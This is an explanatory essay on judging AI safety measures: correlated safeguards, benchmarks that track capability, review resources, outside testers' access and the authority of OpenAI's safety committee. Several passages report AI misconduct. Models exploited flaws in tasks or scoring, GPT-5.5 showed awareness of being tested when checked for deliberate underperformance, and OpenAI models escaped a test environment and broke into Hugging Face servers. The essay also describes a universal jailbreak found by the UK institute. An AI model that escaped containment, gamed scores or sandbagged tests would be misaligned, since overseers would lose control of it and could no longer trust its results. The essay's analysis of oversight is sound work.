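If two layers fail independently, engineers can multiply their chances of failure, so two layers that each fail one time in ten will both fail one time in a hundred. That calculation is wrong when a single fault can disable both.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each layer still fails one time in ten, but half of those failures come from a controller that both layers use. The controller alone then defeats both layers five times in a hundred. In general,

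P(both fail) = c + (1 − c) × a × b

where c is the chance that the shared cause strikes, and a and b are the chances that each layer fails when it does not. Here c is 0.05 and a and b are each about 0.053, so both layers fail about 5.3 per cent of the time, more than five times as often as simple multiplication suggests. A third layer on the same controller would barely help, because the total can never fall below c.

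*Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a failure at a unit that recovers petrol vapour. The unit's overfill protection depended on its basic control system. When that system failed, it left the valves open and the overfill protection failed too, so liquid flowed through the unit and out of its air stack. The emergency shutdown and the overheating protection relied on the same system, but a list of the unit's safeguards would have shown all three protections as separate. HSE therefore told operators to inspect the equipment itself and compare it with the drawings and risk assessments.

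When one cause can defeat several layers of protection, Primatech advises counting only one of them, and a cautious analyst can count the least reliable one. The same rule would shorten many lists of AI safeguards. Suppose a safety committee, an executive and the board must each approve a release, and all three rely on the same set of tests. If the tests miss a dangerous ability, all three may approve the model in good faith. Two classifiers trained on the same examples of dangerous requests may also miss the same disguised request.

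Attackers make it even harder to estimate how often an AI safeguard will fail. Engineers can estimate a valve's failure rate from past use because its failures aren't deliberate. But someone trying to misuse a model can keep rewording a request until it gets past every filter, and can then share the wording with others. Figures for AI safeguards, even from careful tests, therefore deserve less confidence than figures for valves.

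### Tests aimed at the wrong thing

Companies often support safety claims with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks used to score models. A benchmark cannot stop harm by itself. At most, it can help people notice a danger in time to act, and only if the score reflects that danger.

In 2024, Ren, Basart and colleagues examined what safety benchmarks measure in a paper with the same title as the earlier forum post, *Safetywashing*. They gave each of 26 chat models one capability score based on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning. They calculated it using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. The score captured about 71 per cent of the variation between the models.

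They then compared each model's capability score with its results on safety benchmarks, adjusted so that a higher result always meant a safer model. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if both tests rank the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
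|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common human misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 0.78 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts people wrote to defeat a model's safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
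| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −0.88 |

The researchers found that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability. A company could raise its scores on these just by training a bigger model. This is worrying given the last row, because a bigger model would also tend to know more that could help someone make a weapon. The company could truthfully report progress on ETHICS and TruthfulQA while the danger from the man in the earlier example grew.

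A property can be important even if it has a high correlation. The correlation may mean that the problem will shrink as models improve, so safety researchers could work on something else. Ren and colleagues stress that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good, since a test that measured nothing would also have one. They compared different models, so their results do not rule out using a benchmark to compare two safety techniques on the same model. None of these correlations shows whether a good score prevents harm in use.

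Later work supports the main finding but complicates it. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. More capable models tended to do worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. These findings held for models released before October 2024 and for those released after. Tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests and tests of whether it refuses harmless ones were exceptions. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, as one would expect if the tests measure caution.

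One of their examples is BBQ, often the only bias benchmark that companies report for new commercial models. In a typical question, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues caution that they did not separate the effect of general ability, which may affect scores on many tests at once. Weak agreement between safety benchmarks may also mean that a concept such as bias has several parts, rather than that the tests are bad.

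A benchmark's scoring method can also mislead. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. In one of these benchmarks, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and judges whether each was unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 out of 1 on R-Judge's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models tested. It would flag every danger, but it would flag every harmless record too, so nobody would have a reason to act on any particular alert.

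Another benchmark in that study, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. The AgentHarm score that Wang and colleagues used does not distinguish a model that refuses the task from one that tries and fails. Of the 18 models they compared across three benchmarks, the small model Llama-3.1-8B scored as the safest on AgentHarm, but on R-Judge it recognised only 4 per cent of the harmless records as harmless. If a model scores well because it is incompetent, a more capable successor may complete the harmful tasks.

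## Second step: test the resources

A measure with a clear path to the harm still fails if the people running it lack the hours, equipment or information to do the work. An assessor can ask whether requests for resources have been refused, as American prosecutors do, and can also compare what a team has with what its workload requires.

| Resource | What to ask for | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
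| Staff | The number of people doing this work, and the hours each has for it | The number of cases a day, multiplied by the time each one needs |
| Money | What the team can spend without asking another department | The price of the tests, tools and outside experts it needs |
| Computing power | The processor hours the team received last month | The hours its planned tests require |
| Access | The systems and model versions the team can open | The versions that customers and employees use |
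| Information | What a reviewer sees about each case | What a person needs to tell a harmful case from a harmless one |
| Time | The days between receiving the final version and the decision | The days the tests take, including a second round after any repair |

Companies tend to compare a safety budget with last year's, which can be misleading. If a company doubles its review team from 10 people to 20 while daily alerts rise from 1,000 to 4,000, it can truthfully say it has doubled its investment in review, even though each reviewer now has 200 alerts a day instead of 100.

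### A review queue

Suppose this company's software raises 4,000 alerts a day about customers who may be misusing a model, and a reviewer needs six minutes to read a conversation properly and decide what to do. Reviewing every alert would take 400 hours a day. The 20 reviewers each have six working hours a day after meetings and breaks, or 120 hours in total. The company would need 67 reviewers to keep up.

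With 20 reviewers, it can review 30 per cent of the alerts properly and leave 2,800 a day unread. After five days, 14,000 alerts are waiting, which is nearly 12 days' work even if no more arrive. Or it can tell the reviewers to review every alert, which gives them 1.8 minutes for each.

A company whose reviewers look at every alert can truthfully advertise "100% human review". If the same reviewers spent longer on each alert and reached only 30 per cent of them, the company would have to report 30 per cent and would sound less careful. An assessor who hears "100%" should therefore ask for the number of reviewer hours and the number of alerts, and divide the hours by the alerts to find the average time available for each.

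Hurrying through every alert can catch more real cases than properly reviewing a random sample. If a proper review catches 90 per cent of real cases, and the company randomly picks which 30 per cent of alerts to review, it catches 27 per cent of real cases overall. Reviewers who get 1.8 minutes for every alert do better if they spot more than 27 per cent. They may well manage this when the danger is obvious from the first message, but they may well fail when a customer has spread a dangerous project over several weeks of innocent-looking questions.

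The company could also give every alert a one-minute look, which takes about 67 hours, and spend the remaining 53 hours on full reviews of the 533 most worrying alerts. This is probably the best use of 20 people if reviewers can usually spot the danger in the first minute. The company would then have to describe its measure as a quick screening with some full reviews, and an assessor could ask how many real cases the screening misses.

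### Review by doctors at Cigna

To guard against unfair refusals, many American states require a doctor employed by a health insurer to review a claim before the insurer can reject it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, and its partner The Capitol Forum investigated how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, applied this rule. Internal records showed that over two months in 2022 Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

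They did this with a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software checked each treatment against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considered it acceptable, and doctors signed the resulting rejections in batches. One former Cigna doctor said signing 50 took about ten seconds. Former employees said the doctors did not see patients' records, so they lacked information as well as time.

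At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, enough to occupy more than 70 full-time doctors for the two months.

The shortage of time was part of the design. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team created the system, told ProPublica that reviewing every rejection by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and require many more doctors. An ordinary rejection could cost a few hundred dollars to process, according to former executives, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims without looking at them. PxDx made it cheap to refuse them instead. In 2014 Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the list, after estimating that it would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid and save about $2.4 million.

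Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only 5 per cent to do so. One who did was a doctor whose $350 blood test Cigna had refused to cover. Cigna rejected his first appeal. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been medically necessary.

Cigna (2023) replied that July that the media had misrepresented a simple process for paying doctors faster. In a fuller list of eight points, it said that it used PxDx for only about 50 low-cost procedures and automatically paid 94 per cent of the claims it checked this way. It also said that the check took place after treatment, so nobody went without care, and that its medical directors reviewed the claims where the codes did not match. Cigna did not give a different figure in the list for how long those reviews took. The automatic payments do not address that concern either, because the doctors were there to review the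 other 6 per cent. Cigna had also complained that the original article implied it processed every claim this way, but ProPublica pointed out that the article had explicitly said otherwise.

Cigna's best argument is that a doctor's review adds little when a claim for a cheap test lists none of the accepted diagnoses, and that the patient's own doctor can correct the code and resubmit the claim. That may be right for many of the 50 procedures, but it supports automatic rejection with a right of appeal, whereas Cigna had told its customers that a medical director would decide.

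Some of those customers sued. Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case, partly because the customers themselves said that doctors operated the system. The judge rejected that argument in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). He held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" did not fulfil a promise that a medical director would decide. He added that, on the customers' account, a doctor with 1.2 seconds per request could not even oversee the algorithm.

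At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna did. Cigna also produced evidence that three of the six had never had a claim go through PxDx, and the plaintiffs could not rebut it. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), they were still exchanging evidence that August, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages.

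More time would not necessarily make human review effective. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded from research on how people use such systems that they mostly cannot do what these policies expect. They often defer to incorrect advice from an algorithm, and when they overrule it, they often make the decision worse. Green argued that requiring oversight can then do harm, because it makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable and shifts the blame for its errors onto the person overseeing it. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that people can oversee a particular algorithm before relying on them to do so.

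The queue calculation can show that a review is nominal, but not that it is effective. If reviewers have 1.8 minutes for a six-minute job, the assessor has found a serious weakness without having to examine their judgement. Even if they have the full six minutes, the company still has to show that they catch real cases.

### Promised and delivered resources

Announcements about safety resources usually describe what a company intends to provide. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20 per cent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this effort.

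Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests and that it had never come close to the promised 20 per cent. Leike's statement is stronger evidence because he put his name to it and was in a position to know, but it doesn't show how large the shortage was.

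Even if OpenAI had fully kept the promise, the team might have ended up with a small share of the company's computing power, because the words "secured to date" seem to fix the amount as of July 2023. Suppose a company had 100 units of computing power when it made such a promise and set aside 20. If it has 1,000 units three years later, those 20 are 2 per cent of the total. If it also spreads them over four years, the team gets five a year.

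A percentage also does not show what the company counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably may make it safer, and certainly makes it easier to sell. A company could move that work into the safety budget and report a large increase without running any more experiments. The percentage also does not show who decides when the safety team and a product team want the same processors in the same week. A safety team that always comes second may receive its full allocation in the quiet month after a release, when its tests can no longer affect the decision to release.

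The same goes for announcements that a company has moved staff to safety. A hundred engineers who spend two weeks repairing one fault are useful, but they do not amount to a hundred more safety staff. An assessor would want to know what the moved staff are working on, how long they will stay, whether they have the right skills and who is doing their old jobs. If the company has moved them from monitoring customers to investigating its own models, it may have strengthened one measure by weakening another.

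An assessor can get around most of these problems by asking how many processor hours the safety team requested last quarter, how many it received, and which planned tests it dropped or shortened as a result. A company that keeps ordinary records of its computing use should be able to answer. The third answer is the most informative, because a team can have a large budget and still be unable to run the one test that a release depends on.

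### Time and access for outside testers

External assessors depend on the company they are assessing for most of their resources. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, encountered this with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Its specialists looked for ways around the safeguards meant to stop the public from using the model for cyberattacks. After six hours of work, they had a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across many different requests. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test.

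OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration issue prevented AISI from verifying that the final version worked. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the issue was in the deployed version of the model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public anyway. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the company said that outside testers it had engaged had confirmed that the final configuration blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks.

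Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. It accepted that the new safeguards might be robust, and that OpenAI had other protections, such as banning accounts that raise too many warnings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls the safeguards the company's "strongest set" to date, which may well be true, but they could still have a gap.

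AISI's test was more than a nominal measure, because it found a serious flaw and OpenAI changed the safeguards in response. But a repair can fail or open another gap, and AISI, the most independent of the testers, had no result for the version that customers received. An assessor who reads that "AISI tested the model" should ask which version it tested, and whether it had the final version for long enough before release to attack it again.

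Money and computing power also affect what outsiders find. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes AISI tests in which models attacked simulated computer networks. When the testers raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still improving at the highest budget. A tester limited to the smaller budget would have judged the model less dangerous. OpenAI therefore recommends that published evaluations state the budget, the time allowed and the exact safeguards tested. It also warns that a test with far more resources than any real attacker has could make the danger look too great.

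Testers also need time to read the results. When METR tested GPT-5.4, it first estimated that the model could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then read through the model's successes and found that some came from exploiting a flaw in the task or the scoring. Without those, the estimate fell to about six hours. This error overstated the model's ability, but a tester in a hurry could just as easily miss a fault that hid a dangerous ability.

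Apollo Research, another independent evaluator, checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly on a test if a high score might lead OpenAI to block its release. The model answered correctly. But OpenAI had also given Apollo access to the model's reasoning traces, the text it produces while working towards an answer. In 52 per cent of the samples, Apollo found clear signs that the model suspected its behaviour was being tested. The correct answers were therefore weaker evidence of how it would behave in ordinary use, and Apollo could not have known this from the answers alone.

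### Levels of access

An announcement that outsiders have tested a model can refer to anything from a few days of typing questions to a month of access to its internal workings. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three standard levels of external access so that companies, testers and regulators can say which they mean. Each level combines access to the model itself, information about it and time to test it.

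Testers may have black-box, grey-box or white-box access to the model. With black-box access, they can send the model requests and read its responses. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next token, and usually the ability to train the model further on the testers' own data. With white-box access, testers can examine and change everything, including the internal calculations behind an answer.

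| Level | Access to the model | Information | Working days | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without refusal training and the option to switch filters off | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, a summary of the company's own tests, how the safeguards perform | At least 20 | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box, with further training and the filters' responses | As AL1, plus the methods behind the company's tests and the settings used in deployment | At least 20 | Large jumps in capability |
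| AL3 | White-box, with full access to the filters | As AL2, plus full internal reports, details of the training data and the filters' thresholds | More than 20 | Models whose release depends on the results |

Testers with deeper access to a model are less likely to miss a danger. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain request once in 10,000 times. A black-box tester who sends the request 1,000 times has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing that answer at least once. If customers send it a million times, they will get the answer about 100 times. A tester who can see the model's probabilities may be able to spot the risk after a handful of attempts, at least when the answer is short. Deeper access also helps when a model refuses to discuss a virus. The model may have no useful information about the virus, or it may have a great deal and have been trained to refuse. A tester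 who can train the model further can find out which by removing the refusals.

Testers need both time and access, because neither can fully make up for a lack of the other. Some hidden behaviours are very hard to find from outside, however long testers have, and testers need more time to make use of a model's internal workings than to read its answers. Charnock and colleagues suggest that better information or deeper access can partly offset a short deadline, since testers who can see the model's probabilities, for example, need fewer attempts.

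The figure of 20 working days comes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats that as adequate for most evaluations. Actual testing periods have often been much shorter. Charnock and colleagues found that the external testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, which is too short for even the lowest level. Charnock and colleagues write that testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat ones that failed, so they tend to find only obvious problems.

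Companies have reasons to limit testers' access. A tester with grey-box access may be able to work out design details that competitors would want, and a leaked report on weaknesses in the filters would help attackers. Supervising testers takes up employees' time. The company can also change the model during a long test, leaving the final report out of date. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage most of these risks with methods other industries already use, such as confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and testing on the company's premises. They think AL2 is feasible for the leading companies now, but they are less sure of AL3 because no outside evaluator seemed to have tried white-box testing on a model whose files the company keeps private.

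The paper's access levels are based on what companies have made public, so some testers may have had better access than it suggests. The European code is also open to interpretation, so a company could disagree about which level a given model needs. Even so, an assessor would learn far more from "AL1, for five days, on a version before the final safeguards" than from "independently tested".

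## Third step: test the authority

A team with enough people, time and access may discover, a week before a release, that the model is dangerous. What happens next depends on whether anyone has to act on it. Companies are often vague about this. They write that a committee "oversees" or "reviews" releases, which could mean that it can cancel a launch or that it only receives slides afterwards.

An assessor can place the committee on a scale of five powers and ask, at each level, what happens if the committee stays silent, who can override it, who appoints, pays and dismisses its members, and what it has a right to see.

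### A ladder of powers

| Power | What the body can do | If it stays silent | What it takes to proceed against its view |
|---|---|---|---|
| To advise | Give an opinion when somebody asks | The release goes ahead | Nothing |
| To be heard | Put its opinion to the decision-maker before the decision | The release goes ahead once it has had its chance to speak | The decision-maker listens, then decides |
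| To withhold a required sign-off | Refuse a signature that the company's own rules demand | The release waits | Someone changes the rule, replaces the signatory or breaks the rule |
| To stop, subject to a written override | Order a halt at any time | The release goes ahead | A named body, such as the full board, overrules it in writing |
| To stop by law from outside | Order a halt that binds the company | The release waits if the law requires a licence, and otherwise goes ahead | A court or legislature reverses the order |

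The ranking is rough, because a required sign-off is safer than a power to stop in one respect. If the members of a sign-off committee are on holiday, badly informed or afraid of their colleagues, the release waits. Members who can only order a stop have to notice the danger, agree about it and act before the launch date. But a company needs both, because a sign-off covers only the moments that its rules foresee, usually a release. If a model starts attacking other computers during a test, no sign-off is due, and someone needs the power to stop the test at once.

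Allowing overrides can be reasonable, since a safety committee can be wrong and a needless halt can be expensive. Requiring them in writing matters because it records who overrode the stop and why. If any senior executive can cancel a stop with a phone call, the committee can do little more than advise.

The questions about appointment, pay and information apply at every level of authority. A committee with the power to stop a release is weak if the chief executive can replace its members as soon as they use that power, or can choose which test results they receive.

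### The Columbia accident and a test in India

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing during launch, and engineers tried during the flight to get better pictures of the damage. Representatives of NASA's safety organisation attended the meetings where engineers and managers discussed the foam. That August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that these representatives were passive, so engineers could not voice their concerns through them.

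The board blamed the structure more than the individuals. The safety staff got much of their money from the shuttle programme they were supposed to check, and in meetings the programme's staff usually had more information and more analysts. The safety staff had the power to be heard, but when they said nothing, the flight continued as planned.

The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or cost. This authority would control the shuttle's technical requirements and every waiver of them. A programme manager who wanted an exception would then have needed its agreement, so its silence would have blocked the exception instead of allowing it.

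A required sign-off can also fail if people can proceed without it. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. By his account, the board found out and did nothing to stop the wider release. Microsoft disputed this when the newspaper first asked.

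If Kokotajlo was right, the companies' rules required a signature, but the engineers could launch the test without one. An assessor should therefore ask whether the software that deploys a model checks for the approval. Many banks build their two-signature rule into the payment system, so a clerk acting alone cannot send money.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Under the safety framework that OpenAI published in December 2023, the company's leaders decided whether to release a model, and the board of directors could reverse their decision. A release that the leaders approved went ahead unless the board reversed it, and the board could reverse only the decisions it knew about.

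In May 2024 OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee that included the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI turned it into an independent board committee that September. *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*, an article on the Dutch technology site Tweakers, reports that the new committee could delay a release until the model met certain safety criteria. Altman left the committee in 2024, according to *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), a profile of its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter.

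The committee gained some outside backing in October 2025. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, each agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments. Delaware's list is in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), and California's is in an agreement that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with the company.

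Both lists keep the committee in the nonprofit, which controls the corporation. They give the committee authority to require safeguards, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. California's agreement also calls for a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. On those matters, the corporation's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

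On paper, the committee can both withhold a sign-off and order a stop. Kolter has described its powers more modestly, telling O'Brien that it could "request delays" until the company had put certain safeguards in place. In May 2026 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back. A request works as well as an order when the executives agree with it, so his testimony does not show what would happen if they refused.

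#### Silence and scope

The two lists leave it unclear what happens if the committee says nothing. An approval right suggests that a release must wait for the committee's approval, while a power to halt suggests that it goes ahead unless the committee objects. The contract presumably settles this, but OpenAI had not published it when the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed the company's compliance that September. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a November post, explains that a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The company's conclusions "may be reviewed" with its internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. The word "may" could be loose drafting, but it is not the usual word for a compulsory sign-off.

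The power to halt a release would also have been little use in July 2026, because the decisions that mattered were about testing. That month, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain recounts that OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The models crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

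The committee's remit covers model development as well as release, so it could perhaps have ordered a halt. Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee had heard about any of this. In any case, a few part-time directors cannot supervise a test hour by hour. An assessor would want to know who on duty that week could have stopped the evaluation without asking permission, and whether that person knew they could.

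#### Overrides and appointments

Neither list gives the corporation's executives a way to overrule the committee. The nonprofit's board can presumably change the committee's authority, because it defined that authority in a written resolution in September 2024. California's agreement requires the nonprofit to notify the attorney general before any material change to that authority, but does not require his consent.

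This would matter less if different people ran the nonprofit and the corporation. In September 2026, Kolter was the only director who sat on the nonprofit's board but not the corporation's. OpenAI had recently added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Not For Private Gain pointed out that both men run companies that OpenAI profiles on its website as customers.

The attorneys general had foreseen part of the problem and required a second nonprofit-only director by late October 2026. Soon after the critique appeared, Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. He attends the corporation's board only as a non-voting observer, according to Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. His appointment seems to satisfy Delaware's version of the requirement, which is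 only that two directors stay off the corporation's board. California's version requires "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter. A strict reader could take "current" to mean already on the board in October 2025, and Christiano was not.

#### Information and staff

As chair, Kolter may attend every meeting of the corporation's board and its committees, and he receives the same safety information as its directors. This access is broad, but it depends on what the executives tell the directors. If the executives leave out an incident, or have not noticed it, he will not learn of it through his observation rights.

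The committee could make up for this with its own staff. California's agreement requires the corporation to lend the nonprofit the employees and services it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone worked full-time on helping OpenAI's nonprofit oversee the corporation, although the nonprofit had hired people to make grants. OpenAI may have assigned oversight staff without announcing it. But a lawyer in the Musk case asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research. Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said that the corporation "ensures safety". His reply is only weak evidence that the nonprofit lacked oversight staff, because the question was about research.

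Opinions of the committee have varied. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's later testimony about delays is some evidence against this, but he did not say how long they lasted or what they cost.

Not For Private Gain had opposed the restructuring, but its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original proposal. Nathan Calvin, who co-wrote the group's 2026 critique, told O'Brien in 2025 that the commitments could be "a really big deal" or just words on paper. A year later, the formal powers look real, and the main doubt is whether the committee would learn of a danger in time to use them.

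### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Part-time directors learn about many dangers only because employees report them or help outside investigators find them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who did this kind of work. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with the evaluator METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Mikita Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, so that people can catch misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

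Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies, denied leaking a story to the press about new models that would be harder to monitor. They said that the story had in fact damaged their own work. They also answered the particular accusations they had heard:

- Korbak said he had tried to follow the company's policies on outside contacts, which OpenAI was still developing while the investigation went on.
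- Balesni said that he had kept his managers informed, had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and had understood that senior people supported his work.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said that she had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

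*OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reproduces posts in which Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave him only one reason for firing him, the way he had communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. He believed OpenAI really fired him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its models.

OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October, in a text printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the firings had anything to do with raising concerns, and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. They also said the company was finalising contracts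 with outside safety assessors, which the three researchers had feared it would abandon.

The two sides still disagree about how clear the rules were, what the researchers did beyond the events in their letter, and why OpenAI dismissed them. The company did not specify what information each of them had mishandled, as Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* noted, and the researchers have given only their own side. A company is entitled to protect its designs, even from its safety staff, but an outsider cannot tell from these accounts whether OpenAI dealt with a genuine breach, punished critics, or did some of both.

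An assessor can learn something about the committee's authority without settling the motive. Neither side mentioned the committee having a part in the decision, and the researchers appealed to it only afterwards. If executives alone can dismiss the people who deal with outside investigators, they have some control over what the investigators and the committee find out. Even a justified dismissal can silence other employees if nobody explains which rule the person broke. One remedy would be for the committee's chair to examine the evidence before the company dismisses anyone from its safety teams. The company could still dismiss a researcher who leaked trade secrets.

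### Whether a company would appoint people who use a veto

A sceptic could reply that giving a committee more formal power may make it weaker in practice. Executives know that a committee with a veto can block a launch, so they will look for members who are unlikely to use it. They have less to fear from a committee that only advises, so they can appoint blunt members.

Suppose a company is about to release a dangerous model. In this example, which uses invented numbers, blunt advisers would object 80 per cent of the time and the executives would act on 30 per cent of their objections, so the advisers would stop the release 24 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24). A loyal committee with a veto would stop the release whenever it objected, but it would object only 20 per cent of the time. The company would be slightly safer with the advisers.

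The result depends on how much the veto changes the choice of members. In this example, the committee does better than the advisers if it would object more than 24 per cent of the time. If it would object 60 per cent of the time, it is two and a half times as likely as they are to stop the release. The criticism is therefore strongest where executives choose the members freely, and appointment rules can answer much of it.

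Such rules could let an outside body nominate some of the members, and bar anyone whose own business depends on the company. Members could serve fixed terms, with their pay set in advance and not given in shares. The company could remove them only for misconduct, and would have to send its written reasons to a regulator. An empty seat should never count as a yes vote, because executives could then weaken the committee by leaving seats unfilled. The Columbia board used similar reasoning when it proposed that NASA headquarters pay for technical oversight.

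OpenAI's arrangement includes a few of these protections. For example, the committee's chair cannot sit on the corporation's board. But the company's directors choose the committee's members, and neither attorney general's list gives those members fixed terms or protects them from removal.

Christiano's appointment is evidence against the sceptic. The day after he joined, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A company that wanted a pliant committee member would have been unlikely to pick him. But this is only one appointment, and OpenAI made it under heavy public scrutiny. Christiano said that people should judge the company by behaviour they can verify from outside.

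Independence also has a drawback. Like NASA's safety staff, outsiders with no ties to a company usually know less about its systems than the people they oversee, so they need more help from employees to catch up.

### Powers outside the company

A company cannot rewrite the law as it can the rules of its own committee. But many outside bodies that examine AI models have no legal power to block their release. The UK AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies and cannot forbid a release, so OpenAI was free to launch GPT-5.5 before the institute had verified its final safeguards. The accord that technology executives signed at the White House in September 2026, which President Trump called "morally binding", creates no power to block a release either.

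This kind of review can still change what a company does, as it did with GPT-5.5's safeguards. But its influence depends on whether the company is willing to listen, and the more a delay would cost, the more reason the company has to ignore a warning.

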